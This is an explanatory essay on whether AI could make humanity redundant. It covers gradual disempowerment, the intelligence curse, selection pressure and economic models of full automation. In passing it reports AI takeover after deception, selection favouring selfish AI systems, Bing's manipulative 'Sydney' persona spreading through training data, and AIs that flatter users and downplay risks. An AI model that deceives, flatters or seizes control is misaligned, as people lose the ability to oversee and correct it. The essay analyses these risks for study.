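# Could humanity become redundant? AI, human obsolescence, and how hopeful to be about technological change

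## What it would mean for humanity to become redundant

Human redundancy, or human obsolescence, is the idea that machines could one day do so much so well that people are no longer necessary. Samuel Butler raised it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and philosophers and engineers returned to it through the twentieth century. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has since made it a subject for economists and policy researchers too. They disagree about how likely it is, often because they have different outcomes in mind.

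A worker who becomes redundant loses a job but keeps a vote, a family and perhaps a pension. The word is much less clear when it stretches to a whole species. Someone who expects AI to make humanity redundant may be making any of four claims:

- the work claim: the economy can produce what people want without human work;
- the influence claim: people no longer affect what happens;
- the purpose claim: human effort, paid or unpaid, has no practical point;
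- the replacement claim: something else takes humanity's place, or humanity dies out.

### A country that lives on machine income

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, machines grow the food, write the software, treat the sick and build more machines. Nobody has a job. Every citizen holds an equal share in a national fund that owns the machines and pays a generous dividend. An elected parliament sets the fund's rules. It once shut down a profitable line of business because voters disliked it, and the machines stopped doing that work.

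Of the four claims, only the one about work is true of this country. Everyone is alive, and citizens decide what the machines make and can change their minds. Their effort still matters for plenty of things outside production, such as bringing up children, singing in a choir, and working out what the country's goals should be.

In a variant of this story, parliament still sits and the dividends keep coming, but machine-run ministries draft every bill and no member can follow the reasoning well enough to object. People have lost their influence but kept their standard of living. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this combination seriously in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes people living on capital income, government redistribution or a universal basic income while markets turn towards activity that serves machines. In another variant, parliament remains in charge, but machines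 are also better than people at raising children and working out what citizens want. The purpose claim then starts to look true, and the country has moved from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls shallow redundancy (no need for human jobs) towards deep redundancy (no practical need for human effort of any kind).

This shows only that the claims are logically separate, not that a country like the first one could last. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's work and thought, and that they would gradually stop doing so once that dependence ended. If they are right, the influence claim will tend to become true once the work claim does. Much of the disagreement about redundancy is about whether that link holds.

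### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) uses this definition. It reserves "superintelligence" for an AI whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of the best human brains in virtually every field. Economic models define AGI more exactly, as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute (the computing capacity available to run AI systems). This definition is more demanding because economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as plumbing. But a finite amount of compute can still be very expensive, so a society could know how to automate a job and go on paying a person to do it. AGI would therefore not make the work claim true as soon as it arrived.

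The labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, is zero in the imaginary country. In the United States, as Kulveit and colleagues note, it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through the spread of electricity and computers.

In the same paper, disempowerment means that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if they stay well off and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs. In a sudden AI takeover, AI systems seize control and people fail to stop them, perhaps after a period of deception. In gradual replacement, firms, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to machines that do it better or more cheaply, until human participation no longer matters much.

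### Losing influence and losing it for good

Having little influence today differs from having lost it permanently, but writers on the subject easily confuse the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes them and sorts the worst outcomes into three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that the capacity for a viable human civilization is permanently lost, even if people survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people in that condition could be numerous, healthy and rich.

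The paper then uses two quantities for influence. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at time t. The second is a conditional probability:

Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | F)

where F is some specified hazardous process, such as the steady transfer of decisions to machines. The chance of permanent loss, given F, is therefore 1 − Q.

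H can be low while Q is high, or high while Q is falling. Suppose a government hands its whole budget to an AI system for five years, but keeps trained officials on the payroll and a law that returns the power to them on a fixed date. H is low for those five years, at least for budget decisions, and Q may be high. A second government still makes nearly every decision itself, but its last experienced engineers are retiring and nobody is training successors. Its H is high, and its Q may be falling fast. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither number is enough to show that an irreversible loss has already happened. Showing that requires an explanation of why recovery is impossible, and a long period without recovery is not enough.

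Even a good argument that people would be disempowered needs a further step to show that they would go extinct. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some additional mechanism to kill every survivor.

The framework is conceptual. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, H has no agreed unit, and they leave open how influence is spread among people. This last gap matters a lot because a world in which two hundred owners direct all the machines might count as being under human influence, though few of the people without any control would agree.

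### How the idea developed

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, dated 13 June 1863, appeared in the *Press* of Christchurch. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding, much as they breed cattle, and concluded that humanity was creating its own successors. People would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live more comfortably. But machines would still need people to feed, repair and above all build them, at least until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which Butler thought a remote prospect. Butler's people have therefore lost their influence but kept their work, the reverse of the country that lives on machine income. The letter ends by urging the destruction of every machine, but its mock-solemn tone makes it hard to tell how much Butler meant.

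Two years later, in an article of July 1865, Butler took the other side and called it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings destined to triumph over humanity. He described them as extra limbs, and a railway train as a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". On this view machines do not displace people, though they do divide them, because the rich can afford more limbs than the poor.

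The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders gave the idea its best-known title in 1956 with *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, first published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. The book's central idea, which does not concern unemployment, is a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. He argued that people could build it but could neither picture its consequences nor mourn its victims adequately. He also described "Promethean shame", people's embarrassment at feeling inferior to their own products. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs retells one of the book's stories, in which Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander in the Korean War, has a computer calculate whether the United States should intervene. The computer could process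 only what could be expressed in numbers, so the number of people who would die became an entry in a calculation of profit and loss.

None of the four claims quite captures this. The people Anders describes still have jobs and are formally in charge. Anders added a way of losing influence that starts with people themselves, who keep the authority to decide but lack the faculties to use it. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, a sympathetic essay written for socialists, objects that attributing this failing to all human beings hides the conflict between those who own the machines and those who work at them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to much later writing that treats "humanity" as a single body losing control.

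Computing introduced the idea of machines that improve machines. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine can design a better one, an "explosion" follows and people no longer need to work. Good left open whether utopia or extermination would come next, so the claim that machines will do our work was already separate from the claim that they will replace us. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected cheap robots to cause unemployment and thought that human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

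The famous version comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Popular quotations tend to omit that proviso, although the influence claim depends on it. Good also opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the paper was not simply a warning.

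Joy (2000) brought these strands together in a magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, built part of the argument on a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski supposes that machines do everything better than people and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the machines make their own decisions, and people drift into such dependence on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control and everyone else is superfluous to it. The elite might exterminate the rest or keep them comfortable, like domestic animals. Most people lose their influence in both outcomes, even though humans stay in control in the second.

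Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec allowed that governments could tax those industries and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". Joy added the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a microscopic robot could copy itself, and a small group might be able to release one. A self-copying pathogen would kill people whether or not they were still needed, so humanity could die out without first becoming redundant. Joy called for relinquishing such research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had expected a far happier outcome, answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

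### What AI can do in December 2026

Good wrongly guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 2025 El Louadi and Ben Romdhane still classed generative AI as "narrow", fit only for particular tasks, but that label is already dated. AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long jobs with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is harder to say how far this carries over to other work. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a strong result on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan, use tools and finish a job reliably. A system may also have wide permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks. The work claim is not true yet, but existing systems are now capable enough to make it worth testing.

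### Which evidence bears on which claim

On the claim about work, economic models can show under what assumptions wages and labour's share of income would fall if machines could do everything, but they show little about who would then hold power. Data on jobs and pay can test the claim, but only for the machines that exist so far. On influence, the main causal argument is that people keep their say only while others need them. The closest thing to a test of that argument is the history of groups whose work lost its value and of states that could survive without taxing their citizens' work.

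Experiments and usage records show whether people who rely on AI lose skill and judgement. They also provide evidence about influence, especially about whether people could regain it. Surveys and forecasts cover all four claims, but Good's 1978 forecast is a reason to treat such evidence carefully. The purpose claim depends partly on what machines can do, which is a factual matter, and partly on what makes effort worthwhile, which no data set will settle. That second question requires ethical argument, as does the question of whether replacement would be a loss at all, which some writers deny.

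## The argument that people keep influence only while they are needed

In the imaginary country that lives on machine income, nobody works, but parliament still decides what the machines make. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a country could last. They argue that people would lose influence as a side effect of being gradually replaced, even if no AI system rebelled or wanted power.

### The six claims

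The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems respond to what people do, and they produce roughly what people want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
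4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people end up disempowered, and in the worst case cannot keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit control. People exert explicit control deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but implicit control works without anyone intending it. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep its people alive, reasonably healthy and able to read, whatever it thinks of them. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever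 been without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how strong it is.

Much explicit control also depends on people being needed. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a company can ignore a boycott by people with little to spend. Voting is the difficult case for the argument, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works.

### The economy, culture and the state

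Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and most households can spend because somebody in them earns. A café can reliably sell coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages and its customers have wages to spend. If machines do the work, the wages stop, and firms lose their main reason to make what ordinary people want.

Firms have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A human specialist takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay a minimum wage and social contributions for people but not for software. Expectations alone can speed up the change. Few people will spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to take over, so human competition weakens before the machine is ready. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which workers lose out to teams of people and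 AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less well, important work starts to drift from those values while people are still doing it.

In the economic version of relative disempowerment, people are richer than they are today, but most economic activity goes into building and running computers for purposes that no person chose. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Moravec feared, and suppliers stop making necessities for customers who can pay little, though entertainment might still be almost free. Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

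The argument about culture treats beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete and spread from person to person. Because they have always needed human carriers, a doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. Machines that write, recommend and pass on ideas could remove that limit, and a doctrine might then thrive while the people who hold it do badly. Machines have already begun to help a piece of culture survive, though the harm was slight. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies later took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

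People have good reasons to let this happen. An AI companion offers patience and affection at any hour, and AI-made songs and stories are cheap and fit personal taste. Once enough conversation passes through AI, people who stay out of it are also at a social disadvantage. As an example of relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues cite many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, or they are drawn into fighting ideological battles they cannot understand.

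Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because its failure is hard to notice. People notice when they cannot find work, but culture shapes what they want, so they may feel no loss and see nothing to resist. This is plausible but hard to test, since people's contentment could be evidence for capture or against it. Sahoo proposes an index of how much of culture people still make, select and take part in, and of how diverse AI output is. It would measure how far machines had taken over culture, but not whether anyone was worse off.

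Modern states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rivalry between countries pushes governments to automate their armies and administrations, and rulers may like AI officials because they take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Under relative disempowerment, crime falls, services improve and elections take place on time, but ministers rely on AI to draft the law and even to explain it to them, and the police can detect a protest before it forms. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival, issues rules that nobody can read without help, and treats human decisions as a security risk.

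### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as easily as good. People usually expect the systems to correct one another, with the state regulating markets and public opinion restraining the state. The tobacco industry, for example, instead spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

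Protecting people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. Households can spend again, but they now depend on a government that used to depend on them for taxes. If the state also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to any harmful changes that have already happened in the culture.

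Still, mutual influence alone is no reason to expect decline. People currently hold nearly all the wealth and all the votes, and they could use each to defend the other. The argument works only if something also steadily reduces people's influence.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a short workshop paper by Sahoo, suggests that this push could come from governments' attention to visible crises. As officials spend money and staff on whatever is causing outrage, experts on slow-moving dangers leave, and handing decisions to AI looks more and more sensible. Below a critical level of human expertise, rebuilding costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach that point in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting decisions and rules that reserve attention for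 high-impact problems. These periods follow from the feedbacks that Sahoo put into the equations and are not forecasts. The model does show how a safeguard that relies on the disappearing expertise could delay the outcome without changing it.

### The intelligence curse

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it, whereas the "intelligence curse", a theory that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine put forward in 2025, starts with the interests of those who run states and companies. According to the theory, these leaders look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. For example, a government that relies on income tax benefits from good schools, and a software company that is short of engineers gives them free lunches.

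A rentier state has less reason to care, because its money comes from natural resources such as oil. The theory predicts that AGI would put every government in a similar position. Revenue would come from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems, so money spent on educating or supporting citizens would bring no return. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but somebody would need a reason to fund the school. AI could be worse than oil, because oil states still need some workers and have to prepare for the day the oil runs out.

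If the theory is right, one sign that rich countries' incentive to invest in their citizens is weakening would be a growing reliance on corporate taxes, similar to Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about three-quarters of Saudi Arabia's.

In both theories, most people lose their influence once they are no longer needed. Under the intelligence curse, the owners of AI keep theirs, but under gradual disempowerment they can lose it too, because markets and institutions drift away from what any person wants. A well-meaning owner could avert the intelligence curse by choosing to share, but might then lose ground to competitors.

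*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the motive to do so. As a precedent, it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is an overstatement. Rentier states have differed widely in how they treat their people, so incentives cannot be the only thing that matters.

### Competition and selection

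In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks gave a more general reason to expect a steady push. Natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever things vary, their copies keep the variations, and the variations affect how many copies are made. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since companies keep and build on the ones that make money and drop the rest. After many rounds, the systems that spread best become the most common, whether or not they are good for people. Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour selfish systems and thinks it could lead to human extinction.

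Selection also works on institutions. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anarchy as Architect* that competition forces states to adopt effective practices, even ones that are bad for people. Companies face similar pressure. If one company's board takes a week to review a contract and a rival's AI signs in seconds, the board may have to copy the rival or close, even if it fully understands the long-run danger. Competition also makes legal limits on AI harder to maintain, because the more money a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If one country holds back alone, less cautious countries may overtake it.

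But people do much of the selecting. Butler compared the development of machines to cattle breeding, and breeders can select for docility. So a lot depends on what buyers reward. They can easily see whether an AI is cheap, fast and pleasant, but they may not find out until much later whether it served their interests.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson mainly questions how strong the competitive pressure is. A few countries and companies lead in AI. Perhaps dozens of people control them, and these people deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a rival who breaks an agreement. Davidson sees no reason why they would compete so hard that they all lose control, provided that their AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people they serve want. Davidson finds scenarios in which everyone loses influence despite alignment coherent,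 but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson also built the strongest contrary scenario he could and found it more convincing than he had expected. The scenario includes about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular markets. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the belief that an AI's own projects deserve resources. Cautious people start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of wealth.

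A few leading competitors might reach an agreement that hundreds of firms could not. They would still have to decide how to divide the gains, and some might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards.

### Can property, redistribution or votes replace work?

Davidson also thinks that the economic part of the argument leaves out ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between cheaply made copies could push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything left over. People as a group would stay rich, with AI investing on their behalf.

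This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose economic influence, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that people with little saved when AGI arrives could have no way to support themselves afterwards. Even among savers, wealth would probably concentrate. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that the need for human labour has so far limited how unequal wealth can become, because extra hammers are worth less when there are too few people to use them. Machines that could do the work themselves would remove that limit, and a growing share of wealth would go to the descendants of the most patient and skilful AI investors.

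A family could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose its wealth grows by 5% a year after living costs, while the world's total wealth grows by 8%. After fifty years the family is more than eleven times richer, but its share of the total has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. The family has gained influence if influence depends on how much it can buy, but has lost influence if that depends on outbidding others for land or political attention.

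England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Millidge (2025) uses this example in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* to argue that old wealth does not protect its owners during rapid technological change. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, says of the same example that few people now think the aristocracy's decline was bad. Both may be right. The example shows that owners can lose their position, but here they lost it to other people.

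Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot, so people depend more on the courts once wages have gone. People can also hold legal title to something without controlling it. British officials collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Secure property rights are an important assumption here.

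Redistribution could help people without savings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies as AI progresses from a tool to automating some essential tasks, and finally all of them. This comparison can show how a policy would affect inequality, but whether a government would keep the policy once it no longer needed its citizens is a separate question. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model relevant to that question, in which an elite chooses how much to redistribute and everyone else can accept the offer or revolt. The elite offers just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so no revolt happens, but the threat of revolt determines how much the elite offers.

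Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a revolt would leave people with the equivalent of 30% of national income after subtracting the losses it causes. The elite then gives them 30%. If automated police make success so unlikely that a revolt is worth only 5%, the offer drops to 5%. The model supports the fear that redistribution would shrink if people lost the power to resist. It also suggests protecting redistribution through institutions, such as voting rights or constitutional rights to support, because the threat of revolt is usually temporary and the elite may break its promises once the threat passes.

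Pensioners' votes give them plenty of political influence even though they don't work, but they live in countries that depend on other people's work. Votes matter because officials, courts and soldiers act on the result. If machines do those jobs, the effect of a vote depends on whom the machines obey. An automated army could make elections more secure than they are now if it followed only lawful orders from an elected government, or make them irrelevant if it obeyed the president personally. Influence without labour therefore looks possible if the law ties control of the machines to elections before governments stop needing people.

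### Would honest AI advisers help?

People might avoid all this if they were warned in time. Davidson expects leaders to have truthful and extremely capable AI advisers, which would tell them they were about to lose control and help them reach agreements. He also thinks delegation can increase people's control, since a well-aligned AI could pursue their interests more competently than they do. Gradual change also leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully.

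However, an adviser may not work for the person it advises. A government's AI could serve the government as an institution, whose interests are not always those of its citizens or even its ministers. A citizen's own adviser might face thousands of more powerful systems working for a ministry or a large company. People also ignore advice. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have only partly acted on them. An AI that respects its user's wish not to question a cherished belief may never deliver a warning that challenges that belief.

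Honest advisers would also do most for people who already had power. A head of government who learns that she is losing control can change the orders she gives. An unemployed driver with no savings may get equally accurate advice but have nothing to bargain with. Such advisers would make it less likely that everyone loses influence, but would do much less to stop a few people from keeping it all.

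### Conflict and backlash

Jedlička (August 2026) objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the danger. In Jedlička's reading of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society slides towards catastrophe while people look on. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

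Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, opposed by a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict deployment directly, so people seem unlikely to lose influence in the same way everywhere. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the prospect of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed people into action.

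Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that automated surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it put any pressure on the state. They also propose regulation, new democratic procedures and international coordination, which would make no sense if they thought society was bound to stay passive. Their theory explains why some resistance might fail. The writers could strike over AI because studios still needed their scripts, and people who are no longer needed would not have that leverage. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so those historical examples are not very reassuring either.

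The objection is stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent" to mean that there is no realistic way back, and a mass movement could be a way back. Kulveit and colleagues can point out that competition would favour the countries that automate fastest. But they describe such pressures in detail without weighing them against organised opposition, so they have not shown that competition would overcome it everywhere.

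Jedlička does not measure them either, and describes the framework as less than a complete predictive model. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. The main dispute is therefore about timing. People have the most leverage while employers, tax offices and armies still depend on them, but in the relative version of disempowerment that is also when they are growing richer and have the least reason to revolt.

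## Economic models of a world where machines can do all work

People's leverage over employers and governments depends partly on what would happen if they stopped working. Several economists have tried to calculate this for a world in which machines can do every job. Their models are mainly relevant to whether the economy could produce what people want without human work. In some of the models it could, even though everyone still has a job.

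### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats the economy as a long list of types of work, from generating electricity to writing novels. People or computers can do each type. For any one of them,

X = L + Q/α

where X is the total amount of that work, L is the part that people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. If no machine can do the job, α is infinite. AGI means that α has become finite for every job on the list. Restrepo also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

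Restrepo accepts that a machine therapist may lack the human touch, but assumes that enough extra compute can make up for it. He argues that few people would insist on a human if they could have a tireless team of superhuman experts at any hour. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and its price will not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. People may still value such work highly.

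The first result is that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines, while compute doubled every year. Most other production could double too, but repairs could not, so an extra hour of repair work would become more and more valuable. At some point it would be worth using compute for repairs, however large α was. The price of supplementary work does not rise in this way, so people alone may go on doing some of it even though machines could.

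### Why comparative advantage does not reserve jobs for people

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up least to produce. By analogy, people should keep the jobs in which machines have the smallest advantage.

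But comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, and a country that is large enough makes both goods and sets their relative price. A village that trades wine with a continent may produce only wine, while the continent keeps its own vineyards and sets the price the village must accept. Restrepo argues that people would be in the village's position. They would still have something to sell, at a price that depended on what it cost machines to do the same work.

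Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, as Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. The principle shows that people do better by trading with machines than by not trading, which could be true even if their wages don't cover food.

### What happens when people and compute add up

If machines do some of every type of work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves. Total output then becomes

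Y = A(Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, H is all human work measured in compute (the amount it would take to replace everybody), and A is the output from one extra unit of compute. Before AGI, labour and compute multiply each other's effect, so computers produce little without people. Here they simply add up. The derivation assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles output.

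Suppose A is 1 and human work equals 100 units of compute. In a competitive market, workers as a group then earn 100, whatever the value of Q.

| Compute (Q) | Output (Y) | Total wages | Labour share | Fall in output if half the people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages per person stay the same throughout if the population does too. The labour share collapses only because the rest of the economy has grown so much.

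Restrepo concludes that AGI changes how the economy values labour without making it redundant, since each worker still saves compute that could do something else. He also concludes that people "would not be missed". These conclusions seem to conflict, but both are true in the last row. A nurse there does as much good in an hour as in the first row, yet the economy could lose every worker and still produce 99% of its output. Everyone in this economy may have a job, unlike the citizens of the imaginary country that lives on machine income, but it can do without their work almost as easily as that country can.

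A strike by half the workforce reduces output by a quarter in the table's first row and by almost nothing in the last. If people keep their influence only while others need them, they have lost most of their bargaining power by the last row, even though nobody's pay has fallen. The labour share would give some warning of this, but wages would not.

Restrepo estimates that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, based on a 2023 figure. That equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so the world's eight billion people still had far more computing power in total. In the very long run, computers might reach 10^54 operations per second, and human brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. These comparisons cannot be used to predict when any of this would happen, because α depends on how efficient the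 software is as well as on the brain.

People who do supplementary work are not replaced, but their wages are still limited, because employers would buy the compute needed to replace them if it cost less than their wages. Restrepo calls the survival of supplementary work an "intriguing possibility", though Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents it as Restrepo's forecast. Whether such work survives depends on how much of today's work turns out to be supplementary. If none of it is, machines end up doing some of every kind of work.

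### Would workers as a group earn more?

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy cannot be lower than they were before. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, then with constant returns it would produce 1% of what the whole workforce produced before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose whatever the group had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals the group's wages. If the move increased total output, somebody would already have arranged it for profit. So the group's wages must be at least as high as what it could produce in the zone, and the same reasoning applies to all other workers.

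If the zone needs farmland and data centres can pay ten times the old rent, the group can no longer afford the fields it used to farm and loses its fallback. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails when land or energy is scarce, but thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would also help to expand the supply of both. Restrepo also argues that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour, but this is much less reassuring to anyone who rents.

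Barnett thinks that scarce resources could eventually push wages below what a person needs to live. As an invented example, suppose landowners receive a tenth of all income under a standard production function, and AGI multiplies the workforce (human and artificial) and its equipment by a thousand while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises only about 500-fold, so each worker's wage halves unless better technology doubles productivity.

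A doubling is a modest requirement for an economy with a thousand times as many researchers, and Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for years. But technology must eventually reach physical limits, while the number of machines could keep growing. In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, people died, labour became scarce and wages eventually recovered. An AI system only has to earn its running costs, so this floor under wages would no longer exist. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These probabilities are personal judgements, not results from the production function.

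*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) addresses the common question of why anyone would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. With constant returns, the answer is that a kilowatt-hour becomes expensive because it can now produce many valuable things. In almost every model, full automation increases output and shrinks the labour share, so whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is larger. Wages fall most reliably when growing numbers of robots leave each worker with fewer natural resources to use. Trammell thinks this pressure is currently weak because only a small share of income pays for such resources.

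Wages can also fall without crowding. If machines that work on their own improve faster than tools that help people, owners might move their capital from the tools to the machines. Workers would then become less productive, like a carpenter whose employer stopped buying saws, even if wood were plentiful.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Restrepo's proof describes the long-run outcome, and the transition could be much rougher. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they require and lets automation move steadily up the ranking. Each advance makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so labour becomes less scarce. The productivity gain matters more at first, but the crowding later outweighs it.

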